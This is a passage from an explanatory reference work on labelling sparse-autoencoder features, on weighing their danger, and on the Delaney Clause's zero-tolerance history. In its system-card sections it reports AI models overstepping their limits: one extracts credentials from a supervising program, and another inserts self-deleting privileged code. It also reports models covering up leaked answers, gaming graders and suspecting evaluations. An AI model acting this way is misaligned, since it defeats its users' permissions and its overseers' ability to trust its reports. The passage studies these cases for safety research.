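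Writing labels has become cheap. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated that automatically interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Paulo and colleagues later estimated that writing labels with Llama 3.1 costs $200 per million features.

At their prices, checking the labels with Llama, using both detection and fuzzing, costs about $12,600 per million features, over 60 times the cost of writing them. For the 11.7 million live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, the labels would cost about $2,300 and the scores about $148,000. Both models date from 2024, so prices today will be different, but checking will probably still cost more because the scoring model has to read many more excerpts.

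### Where labels go wrong

The quality of labels varies a lot. Paulo and colleagues show the labels of eight features that were strongly active on one sentence, and they did not select these features for good scores. Detection scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.95, and four of the eight were 0.71 or lower. The best label described feminine pronouns and nouns that indicate a woman. The worst described verbs of "necessity, ability, preparedness, or opportunity", which could cover a large share of English prose. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the labels barely improved scores, and human-written labels scored about the same. Label quality is therefore probably limited by the evidence or the features, rather than by the writer.

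One common mistake is to name a feature after only the texts that activate it most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that such labels are precise but fit weaker activations poorly. Labels based on the full range of activations fit more of them, but can be too vague to be useful.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post from shortly after the Claude 3 Sonnet study, estimates by eye from Anthropic's graph that the name "Golden Gate Bridge" fits less than 10% of that feature's activations. A reply to the post argues that strong activations deserve more weight, because removing weak ones does less damage to the model's predictions. That seems right for understanding what the feature mostly does, but it helps less if a feature is to be used as an alarm. The post points out that shutting down a model whenever its "code error" feature is active would cause many false alarms,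 and that raising the threshold would miss some real errors.

A label can also be accurate and still fail to identify the feature. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026), Jordan McCann points out that many features may fit the same description. Chemists have this problem with isomers, molecules made of the same atoms in different arrangements. Hollender and colleagues describe a search for 2,6-xylidine in which several isomers matched the library very well, so the software gave each a low probability of being the right one.

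The usual scores seldom catch a label that is too broad, because the texts that should not activate the feature are chosen at random. EleutherAI describes a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but random text rarely contains "stop" in other contexts, so the test would seldom expose the error. Excerpts that activate neighbouring features would be a harder test. EleutherAI also found that its scoring model completely failed to recognise wrongly marked tokens in fuzzing, so high fuzzing scores call for some caution too.

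Another problem is that most labels describe what activates a feature but not what it does. EleutherAI found a feature that was active on punctuation and common words such as prepositions, and the labelling model could find no pattern in them. The feature's effect was much clearer, as it made words such as "she" and "her" more likely to come next. Paulo and colleagues found a similar feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that made the model produce words about reputation, although its detection score was only 0.6. Among the features they tested, those with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. An investigator who discarded every feature with a poor input-based label would lose some whose effects are easy to describe.

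### Labels without example texts

Researchers can also estimate a feature's effects from the model's weights, without running any text. A language model ends by multiplying its activations by a matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, apply the same step to the direction of a single feature:

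$$u_i = \mathrm{norm}(d_i)\,W_U$$

Here $d_i$ is again the direction of feature $i$, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before the final step. The largest numbers in $u_i$ belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, those tokens included "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". A similar calculation with the SAE's encoder shows which input tokens tend to activate a feature.

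Liu and Deng counted a feature as "semantic" if its top tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its effect was concentrated on a few of them. About 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed, averaged over layers. These shares depend on cutoffs they set partly by inspection. To check that the passing features had the predicted effects, they switched off 100 of them in each of several layers and compared each with a similar feature that had failed. The passing feature had the larger effect on its top token in 88–100% of pairs.

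The other three quarters may still be meaningful. Some direct the model's attention, which determines which earlier tokens the model draws information from. Switching off one of these features changed attention far more than switching off a comparable feature of another kind. A label such as "feminine pronouns" can't describe this role, so some features may never have a good short label.

A newer approach trains a language model to write the label from the feature's direction. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inserts this direction into the model's own activations and trains the later layers to produce the feature's existing label. After training on 48,000 examples, the best version agreed with existing labels for 52.3% of new features of ordinary quality. Agreement was 56.1% on a sample with stricter quality checks, and 80.5% on a sample from the start of the dictionary,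 where SAE training places the features it prioritises. At a late layer of the same model, agreement on ordinary features was below 27%, but that version was trained on less data.

Meng and colleagues stress that agreement with the existing labels does not show that a new label is correct, because the existing labels came from example texts and may be wrong. For one feature, the existing label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the new one was "forever". The token that activated the feature most strongly was always "forever", which favours the new label. The method does not require collecting examples, but somebody still has to check the labels.

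### Describing a whole activation in prose

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) skip the dictionary altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activations for a single token and writes a few paragraphs about them. The other, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activations. Training minimises

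$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - R(z)\|^2\right]$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $z$ is the description and $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. This is the same kind of error that an SAE minimises, with prose in place of a short list of active features. The trained NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

This formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a passage, and trained both copies on its descriptions. The verbalizer therefore started out writing readable text, and they added a penalty to keep it from drifting too far. They also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the verbalizer's descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most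 of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the words.

The descriptions have helped investigators find things they might otherwise have missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the model were treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

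In a more controlled test, AI agents had to find the hidden motive of a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were graded. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) succeeded 12–15% of the time without seeing the training data. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive that connected them.

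NLAs also suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Because nobody can check a model's suspicions directly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic, and the measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in every case. They treat the percentages as a way to compare tests, not as estimates of how often the model believes it is being tested.

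Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions made false claims about the text at a "substantial rate", which did not fall with training. One description mentioned a phrase about wearing a white jacket that was nowhere in the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. A reader can check these claims against the text, but not claims about what the model was planning. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could also infer something plausible that the activations do not contain.

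With NLAs, nobody has to label millions of features before reading a transcript, but there is a new backlog of descriptions to check. Each token produces about 500 tokens of description, so a 10,000-token transcript, roughly the practical limit, would produce five million tokens with an unknown number of errors. Investigators therefore read selected passages and test the most interesting claims by other means.

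SAE features are one means of investigating a puzzling transcript. In one test, researchers rigged a tool for running code to give Claude Opus 4.6 the wrong answer, 492, to an arithmetic problem. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. Attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output, supported this by pointing to features for "ends with 91" that were already active on the original problem. Investigating a single transcript this way takes much less work than assessing a dictionary, but it does not produce an inventory of what the model contains. A dangerous tendency that never appears in the selected passages would remain unknown.

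### A proposed confidence scale for feature labels

Charbonnet, McDonough and colleagues adapted the chemists' levels for PFAS, a large family of persistent pollutants with few reference standards. The scale below adapts them for feature labels. It is a proposal original to this reference work, and nobody has tested it in practice.

| Level | What researchers can report | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
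| 5 | A numbered direction | The feature is live but has no label |
| 4 | A draft label | A person or model has written a label that is untested or has failed its tests |
| 3 | A tentative label | The label predicts which new texts activate the feature, at weak as well as strong activity (3a), or how the output changes when researchers steer the feature (3b) |
| 2 | A probable label | The label passes both tests |
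| 1 | A confirmed label | The label also holds in cases where researchers already know the right answer, and it distinguishes the feature from its neighbours |

Most automatic labels, including those from verbalizers, would start at Level 4. Level 3 has two branches so that a feature with a clear effect, such as the one for reputation, doesn't count as unexplained just because its inputs are hard to describe. Researchers would need to agree on pass marks for the tests, or laboratories would apply the levels as unevenly as they did with house dust. A report should also give the scores behind the level. The level covers only the feature's meaning, so evidence that the feature is real, such as whether it reappears with other seeds, belongs in a separate entry.

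Level 1 will be hard to reach for the labels that matter most to safety, such as deception, because they have no equivalent of the reference standard a chemist can often buy. The nearest substitute may be a model like the one in Anthropic's test, whose hidden motive the researchers know because they put it there.

When Anthropic forced the Golden Gate Bridge feature far above its normal range in a public demonstration, the model brought up the bridge constantly, so the label "Golden Gate Bridge" passes the test for effects. It fails the test for inputs if the blog post is right that most of the feature's weaker activations have little to do with the bridge, which would put the label at Level 3b on the scale. A narrower label, "Golden Gate Bridge, when strongly active", also fits the inputs and could be at Level 2.

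The blog post suggests a test that could help raise it to Level 1. Researchers would find every occurrence of the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" in a large body of text and measure how active the feature is on each. They would also need to show that the label does not fit the neighbouring features for San Francisco equally well.

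## Why the presence of a feature is not evidence of danger

Researchers can know that a feature is real and has an accurate label without knowing how dangerous the model is. A model might use a feature for biological weapons to assist a terrorist, summarise a history book or refuse a request. Toxicologists address the same problem with chemicals by distinguishing between hazard, exposure and risk.

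### Hazard, exposure and risk

Hazard is the harm a substance can do, exposure is how much of it reaches someone, and risk is the resulting chance of harm. Suppose a pesticide's hazard is that it damages rats' livers at a daily dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. If apples contain 0.3 milligrams of it per kilogram, a 60-kilogram person who eats 200 grams of apple a day takes in 0.06 milligrams, or 0.001 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. That is one ten-thousandth of the dose that harmed the rats. A farm worker who mixes the concentrated product without gloves could absorb thousands of times more, and so face a much higher risk from the same hazard.

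The risk from a feature depends on its hazard and its exposure. The hazard is whatever harmful thing the model might do if the feature were strongly active. The exposure is how often and how strongly the feature is active in real use, and what the model's output can affect. An agent that can delete a company's files has more ways to do damage than a chatbot whose user reads every answer.

Feature labels name things in the world, so readers can easily mistake the danger of the thing for the danger of the feature. Anthrax is dangerous, but the danger of an anthrax feature depends on what the model does differently when that feature is active. Templeton and colleagues draw a similar distinction between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying.

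### A ladder of claims

Calling a feature dangerous usually involves several claims at once, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Why the feature could still be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents the concept | A label that predicts which new texts activate the feature | It may never be active when the model does anything harmful |
| The feature is active in a given case | A record of its activity on that transcript | The model may only be reading about the concept |
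| The feature can change the output | Steering | The effect may need strengths that never occur naturally |
| The feature changes the output in ordinary use | A change in behaviour when researchers remove the feature's natural activity | The feature may make the model more cautious |
| Harm results | A record of damage to people or systems | It isn't harmless, though such cases may be rare |

Researchers don't have to establish these claims in order. For example, they can use steering to show that a feature can change the output, even if no one has yet seen it active in a real conversation.

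A feature's activity alone can be weak evidence of a model's goals. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet innocuous questions about itself, such as "How are you doing?", and looked for features that were active on these but not on a question about the weather. They found features for ghosts and souls, being trapped, and AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. They warn that these findings do not imply malicious goals. The model might, for example, use a feature for harmful AI when explaining that its developers trained it to be harmless.

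Strong activity is also a poor guide to influence. In another test, the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Templeton and colleagues switched off each active feature in turn and measured how much less the model favoured "Sacramento" over "Albany". Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. A feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team, was among the five most influential but only the 70th most active. The researchers call this example somewhat cherry-picked, but even one such case shows that a feature can have a large effect without being among the most active.

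### The "mere existence" argument

Claude 3 Sonnet had features for deception, treacherous turns, hiding one's strength and producing biological weapons. Templeton and colleagues argued that the "mere existence" of such features should not change anyone's estimate of how dangerous models are.

Their argument starts from the fact that researchers already knew models could behave in these ways. A model may do so if its safety training is inadequate, or if a user gets around that training with a specially written prompt (a jailbreak). Finding a feature for flattery in a model already known to flatter people tells researchers something about where the model represents flattery, but they already knew about the behaviour. This premise is strong for well-documented behaviour but weaker for behaviour that nobody has yet seen in a model.

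The next premise is that ordinary training should produce these features anyway. A model trained on varied text has read many stories about betrayal, flatterers and killer robots, and representing these subjects helps it predict what comes next. A safe model would therefore have the features too. Bayes' rule shows why this matters:

$$\frac{P(D \mid F)}{P(S \mid F)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(F \mid D)}{P(F \mid S)}$$

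Here $D$ means that the model is dangerous, $S$ that it is safe, and $F$ that researchers find the feature. The last fraction compares how likely the finding is in each case. Suppose an investigator thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and expects to find a deception feature in 99% of dangerous models and 98% of safe ones. Finding the feature raises the estimate only to 10.1%. If the investigator instead observes the feature active while the model hides a mistake, and expects to see that in 20% of dangerous models but 1% of safe ones, the estimate rises to 69%. These numbers are invented, but they show why evidence about when a feature is active can matter much more than evidence that it exists.

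Representing a behaviour differs from engaging in it. A model needs some representation of deception to notice that a user is describing a fraud, and a representation of security flaws to repair them. The same feature may also take part in harmful behaviour, so an investigator has to look at what the model does.

A feature's presence can be evidence of danger when the feature is surprising. If a developer had removed every text about biological weapons from the training data, a detailed feature for producing them would be good evidence that the filtering had not worked. A feature that ordinary text cannot explain would also be informative, such as one for a particular flaw in the software that graded the model during training. Templeton and colleagues still considered the features they found worth investigating. They wanted to know when these features become active, including during jailbreaks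 and requests for help with weapons.

### What extreme steering shows

To test whether such features affect the output, Templeton and colleagues clamped them, which means holding a feature at a chosen value whatever the text. In the notation used earlier, clamping feature $i$ at five times its maximum replaces the activations $x$ with

$$x' = x + (5\,a_{\max} - a_i)\,d_i$$

where $a_{\max}$ is the feature's highest observed activity. If the feature would otherwise be inactive, this adds an arrow five times as long as the longest one the researchers had seen for it.

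One experiment steered a model with a feature for unsafe code. Without steering, the model wrote a short C program that set aside enough memory for a piece of text, copied the text there and released the memory. With the feature at five times its maximum, the program set aside one byte too few, so the copy ran past the end of the space, a common security flaw called a buffer overflow. The program also never released the memory.

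In another, a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". The unsteered model replied that the saying was old and well known. When a feature for sycophantic praise was set to five times its maximum, the model called the user "an unmatched genius" and predicted that the saying would enter the annals of history.

These results show that the features can influence the output in the way their labels suggest, but not that the model normally writes unsafe code or flatters people. Its unsteered answers to the same prompts were fine. Steering also overrides whatever normally determines when the feature is active. Because features overlap, a steering vector that large may disturb many others that are not part of the behaviour under study.

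Templeton and colleagues make a similar point about a feature for hatred and slurs. When they forced it to 20 times its maximum, the model alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. They write that this doesn't mean the model would make racist remarks when operating normally, and that they may have forced it to do something its training had taught it to resist.

The closest counterpart to extreme steering in toxicology is a test that gives animals much larger doses than people would ever receive. Such a test can reveal a hazard, but estimating the risk at ordinary doses takes further evidence. Extreme steering is more directly relevant when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then steer the model in the same way. But they could also retrain it, so a steerable feature may add little to what they could already do.

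### What was active when Claude Mythos Preview misbehaved

Developers publish reports called system cards on their models' abilities and safety. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) included evidence from mechanistic interpretability for the first time. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners, goes much further. Researchers examined SAE features while the model did things its users had not wanted.

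In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model had no signing credentials. When the model reported this, the user replied that it had managed to sign before. The model then searched the files for access tokens and tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A feature for security risks and data leaks became active when the model first inspected that program, and grew stronger during the memory search. Another feature, for unsafe and risky code, peaked when the model suggested tools for copying out the memory. Anthropic concluded that the model may have represented its actions as unsafe or as crossing a boundary, but found no clear evidence that it knew they were wrong.

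The researchers then steered the model on this transcript by adding the direction of the "unsafe and risky code" feature to the activations at every token, or subtracting it. Adding it strongly suppressed the search for credentials, which it might have been expected to encourage. Often this was because the model stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. Subtracting the direction also reduced the search, but in this case because the model did not consider inspecting the supervising program and pursued the task by ordinary means.

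In some other settings, a moderate push towards such a feature increased the unwanted action, while a stronger push suppressed it. Anthropic suggests that these features represent both the idea of a forbidden action and a negative judgement of it, so a weak push could introduce the idea and a strong one could trigger a refusal. It supports this by noting that the ten emotion directions most similar to the unsafe-code feature were all negative and intense, including "hateful" and "disgusted". This is weak support, because even the three closest had a cosine similarity of only 0.13, or an angle of about 83 degrees. The steering results are more persuasive, and because of them we can't safely assume that more of a worrying feature means more danger.

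Two other cases involved concealment. In the first, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it planned to insert code into a configuration file that would run with higher privileges. It designed the code to delete itself afterwards and gave a plausible reason in a comment, which was to keep later file comparisons clean. While it wrote and cleaned up the exploit, features for strategic manipulation and for concealed or deceptive actions were active.

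In the second case, the model had been told not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and privileged information became strongly active. The model submitted the leaked number without disclosing how it had found it, and widened the margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. Features for avoiding suspicion were active at that point.

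The evidence in these two cases is behaviour and feature activity, with no steering test to show that the features contributed to the behaviour. The transcripts would have been troubling even without the features, since the model wrote out much of its reasoning. The features mainly give a better idea of when an accident became a cover-up.

Anthropic also studied a larger group of destructive actions from real coding sessions inside the company. These included deleting files without being asked, overwriting another developer's work, and changing a live database when the user had only asked for a diagnosis. Researchers cut each transcript just before the destructive action, had the model continue many times, and compared how often it took that action under different kinds of steering. Steering with directions for emotions and personality traits had the most reliable effects. The researchers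 had found these directions by contrasting activations on different kinds of text, without using an SAE.

| Direction added | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful traits, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" | More | Fewer |

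In sessions without steering, directions for positive emotions were more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought in similar transcripts, while those for negative emotions and careful traits were less active. The directions that changed behaviour under steering therefore also showed the expected differences without it. This is the system card's best evidence that these directions influence behaviour in ordinary use, although the correlation in unsteered sessions could have other causes.

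All these experiments used earlier versions of the model. Anthropic believes that destructive behaviour was much rarer and less severe in the final version, and it had not observed the cover-ups there. It also found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. This limits the comparison with a chemical, whose molecules are the same in every sample. A feature's hazard depends on the rest of the model, so an assessment of one version may not apply to the next.

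### Using activity as a lead

A feature's activity proves little on its own, but it can direct people to behaviour they might otherwise miss. During the post-training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored features for deception, unsafe behaviour and other chosen concepts. It flagged a transcript when a feature's peak activity reached the 99th percentile of a comparison set. By design, about 1% of transcripts like those in the comparison set would pass that threshold for each feature. An AI system grouped the flagged transcripts, and the researchers removed groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People then reviewed the most concerning of those that remained.

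In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for information about how its work would be scored while a feature for strategic manipulation was active. In a less clear-cut one, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing was active as it considered this, even though emptying the files was a valid solution. Anthropic worried mainly that rewarding the model for something it represented as wrong might encourage it to ignore other restrictions.

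### Evidence from later system cards

Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, sometimes still took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model indicate that it is aware these actions are transgressive while it takes them. Earlier analyses of Mythos Preview found something similar, and the new results make it less likely that those findings were limited to a few unfinished versions. But both sets of results come from the developer, and outside researchers cannot repeat the steering without access to the model's weights.

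These cards also show that test measurements can be a poor estimate of exposure. In 7.6% of Mythos Preview's turns in automated tests, Anthropic found signs that the model suspected it was being evaluated, usually without saying so. In internal coding sessions, it found such signs in only seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%. Anthropic warns that the rate could be higher in real use when more is at stake. For Mythos 5, it found that awareness of being graded increased during training but was lower in deployment.

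Anthropic raised its overall estimate of danger later in the year because of what models had done. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, separates whether models are misaligned from how much harm to expect and whether safeguards would limit it. The estimate was still "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

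### Objections

A harmless-looking feature may become dangerous in combination with others. The experiments on destructive actions partly support this objection, since hardly anyone looking for hazards would have started with "peaceful". In the credential search, features for persisting after failure, trying a fallback method and finding a reward were also active, though each would be useful in ordinary programming. Anthropic speculates that the model's drive to finish the task outweighed its assessment of the risk.

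Nobody could test every combination, because the live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary form about 68 trillion pairs. The features active on an average token form at most about 45,000 pairs, so researchers can look for combinations in transcripts where something went wrong, but only after the behaviour has occurred at least once. The objection is a good reason not to declare a feature safe because of its label, but it does not make a worrying label better evidence of danger.

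Another objection is that a feature may become relevant only in new situations. A model could behave well in every test but misbehave when it encounters a rare trigger, and records of ordinary use would show no sign of this beforehand. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

This objection seems correct, and it means that any estimate of exposure needs an expiry date. Regulators face a similar problem when farmers start using an approved pesticide on a new crop. For features, a new tool or a new group of users would be a reason to measure again. Extreme steering can help by showing what might happen if a rarely active feature became strongly active. Some evidence also suggests that features remain recognisable in unfamiliar settings. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs only on text,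 but the unsafe-code feature was also active on pictures of people bypassing security measures, and a feature for software backdoors was active on pictures of hidden cameras. Still, any feature in the dictionary could become relevant later, so that possibility gives no reason to single out the ones with worrying labels.

A worrying feature may also help keep a model safe. When someone asked Claude 3 Sonnet how to make methamphetamine, the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" in its refusal was one associated with drugs, theft, slurs, violence and abuse. In another test, the model falsely claimed to have forgotten a word when a user asked it to. When Templeton and colleagues increased the activation of a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget.

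Suppressing such features could therefore make a model less safe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse when researchers reduced its internal representations of being tested. One possible explanation is that the model behaves worse whenever it does not suspect a test. Another is that wondering whether a request is a test may be one of the ways it recognises misuse. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that it should not be very difficult to check the second explanation.

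However, a feature's role in caution does not prove that the model will act safely. The unsafe-code feature was active at its natural strength during the credential search, and the model continued searching. Before removing a feature with a worrying label, developers would need to suppress it in tests and check whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

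## Zero tolerance, when the instrument decides what zero means

Estimating how much harm a finding could do takes a lot of evidence. A law can avoid the need for an estimate by forbidding any amount of the thing found. In the United States, the Delaney Clause of 1958 barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, at any dose. Congress added a similar clause for colourings in 1960.

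James Delaney, the New York congressman behind the clause, had led a two-year inquiry into chemicals in food. The National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) recounts that the FDA at first opposed the clause because its own bill already required additives to be safe. A House committee approved the bill without the clause, but Delaney persuaded it to add it in the about two weeks before the House debate. Only one congressman openly objected, saying the clause would be impossible to administer.

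### How instruments tightened an unchanged law

The clause applies to "food additives", a term that covers most substances whose use can reasonably be expected to leave them in food, including chemicals from packaging and processing. Although the clause does not mention detection, it came to cover more substances as chemists found traces of more chemicals in food.

Merrill (1988), a law professor and former chief counsel to the FDA, notes in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* that until 1955 chemists usually reported pesticide residues below 0.05 parts per million as zero. When FDA researchers tested 120 foods between 1980 and 1982, they found 60 chemicals, 39 of them below that level. With 1955 methods, they would probably have missed all 39.

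By the 1970s the FDA faced many traces of carcinogens that it considered harmless but the law seemed to forbid. It responded by interpreting the law more narrowly. For example, it decided that "additive" meant the whole product. A dye containing a trace of a carcinogen could therefore stay on the market if the dye itself had not caused cancer in tests.

### The argument that no dose is known to be safe

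In late 1959, health secretary Arthur Flemming warned Americans about contaminated cranberries. A few months later, he gave Congress the scientific case for zero tolerance, saying that nobody could "tell us with any assurance at all how to establish a safe dose" of a substance that causes cancer. People already encountered some carcinogens they could not avoid, and he saw no reason to add more deliberately.

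The main objection is that regulators do not need a perfectly safe dose if they can show that the risk is tiny. In the 1970s they began to estimate the risk from low doses by extrapolating from the effects of high doses on animals, making pessimistic assumptions where evidence was missing. In 1986 the FDA used such estimates to approve two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both had caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists put the lifetime risk at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The FDA argued that such risks were de minimis, or too small for the law to regulate.

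In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit agreed that the risks were trivial. Eating one peanut every 250 days, with the permitted amount of aflatoxin, a mould poison, carries about nine times the risk of the red dye. But the court ruled, "with some reluctance", that the clause had no exception for small risks. In 1960 a House committee had rejected scientists' proposal to let officials permit minute amounts. The court also noted that a strict ban could make people less safe, because a manufacturer that had to give up a dye with a one-in-20-million cancer risk might switch to one with a one-in-10-million risk from some other kind of toxicity.

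Flemming's argument was therefore stronger in 1960 than in 1986. Risk estimates still depend on assumptions, and the court acknowledged that choosing them is partly a matter of policy. But the estimate for the orange dye would have to be too low by a factor of 19,000 for the risk to reach one in a million.

### The argument from distrust of agencies

Flemming also answered the complaint that the clause took decisions away from scientists. They could still judge whether a substance causes cancer, he said, but after that "the limits of judgment have been reached". Turner (1998), in *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, defends this division of labour, in which scientists establish the facts and elected politicians decide how much risk the public should accept. Otherwise, Turner argues, an agency under pressure from industry might call a risk negligible because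 a ban would be expensive. The Los Angeles Times' *Opening the Door for Carcinogens* similarly criticized a "highly politicized EPA" that could decide for itself which cancer risks were negligible.

A strict rule still leaves officials with discretion, because they have to decide whether an animal test was sound, whether benign tumours count, and which substances are additives. These decisions get less public attention than an open decision to accept a risk, and officials who know that a finding will trigger a ban have a reason to avoid making one. According to Merrill, the FDA had relied on the clause to refuse a substance only four times, and some observers thought the agency was slow to call any additive a carcinogen.

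One example is selenium, a nutrient that the FDA proposed to allow in animal feed in 1973 despite a link to liver tumours in laboratory animals. The tumours had appeared only at doses high enough to damage the liver, which was a reasonable scientific argument for a safe dose. But the clause made no exception for safe doses, so the FDA had to argue that the clause did not apply to substances of this kind.

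Congress could also block an unpopular ban, as it did after consumers and manufacturers protested the FDA's 1977 proposal to ban the sweetener saccharin. The clause did still allow critics to take the FDA to court and win when the agency openly claimed the power to ignore small risks.

### The argument that a ban is simple to enforce

A regulator applying a zero rule does not have to calculate how potent a substance is or how much of it people eat, but the rule still proved complicated for pesticides.

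Under a 1954 law, regulators could weigh a pesticide's benefits against its risks when they set a residue limit for raw crops. The same limit covered processed food unless processing concentrated the residue above it. The residue then counted as a food additive, and the Delaney Clause applied. The National Research Council called the consequences the "Delaney paradox".

*The Current System*, a chapter of its report, illustrates this with two pesticides for apples. X causes cancer in animals and Y does so more weakly, but only Y's residues become slightly more concentrated in apple products. The EPA might therefore have to ban Y, which would lead growers to use more X and increase the cancer risk. Newer pesticides were also at a disadvantage because companies had tested them more thoroughly, making it more likely that someone had found a problem. By then the EPA had concluded that 53 of 289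 food pesticides caused tumours in animals, but it had not used the clause to revoke any existing limit for processed food.

Turner replies that the EPA largely created the paradox itself, since it could have raised the limits for raw crops enough to cover processing. That would have satisfied the clause, but only by permitting more of a carcinogen on the crop.

The EPA instead tried to exempt negligible risks. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Les v. Reilly* (1992), it had approved four pesticides before there was any evidence that they caused cancer, and it kept their approvals after finding in 1988 that they did. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the Ninth Circuit ruled against the EPA, as the D.C. Circuit had ruled against the FDA.

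The ruling did not make enforcement simple. The EPA's *Revocation of Pesticide Food Additive Regulations* (1996) covers 26 processed-food limits that the agency had proposed to revoke for violating the clause. Before deciding, the agency changed how it estimated residues. For crops that are mixed during processing, it used an average from field trials instead of the highest single result. It also accounted for dilution when people prepare food. Under the new method, 13 of the 26 uses needed no separate limit, so the clause did not apply to them.

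The fungicide mancozeb shows how fine the distinctions became. The EPA expected residues of about two parts per million in oat, barley and rye bran, while the revised limit for the raw grains was one part per million. The clause applied to oat bran, which people eat as it is, but not to barley and rye bran, because preparing them dilutes the residue.

Congress ended the dispute in 1996 without an opposing vote. It removed pesticide residues from the definition of food additives and required a "reasonable certainty of no harm" from them in both raw and processed food. The accompanying report interpreted this as a lifetime cancer risk of no more than one in a million. The reform also called for an extra tenfold safety margin for infants and children. The Delaney Clause remained in force for other food additives, colourings and animal drugs.

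### What counts as "no residue" in meat

The closest precedent for a zero rule about features concerns diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that makes cattle grow faster and causes cancer. The 1958 clause stopped the FDA from approving new DES products, although companies with earlier approvals could keep selling theirs. In 1962 Congress created an exception, the DES proviso. It allowed a carcinogenic drug or feed additive if it did not harm the animals and methods prescribed or approved by the FDA detected "no residue" in food from them.

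The exception therefore depended on how well the approved method worked. The Office of Legal Counsel's *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995), a Justice Department opinion, shows that politicians understood this from the start. Industry witnesses feared that they would lose their approvals to a "never-ending search" for more sensitive methods, and Flemming assured them in 1960 that the government had no such plan. Congresswoman Leonor Sullivan had the opposite concern. The government had already spent $10 million removing hormone-treated chickens from sale after new tests found residues that earlier ones had missed. She tried to have the proviso deleted but failed.

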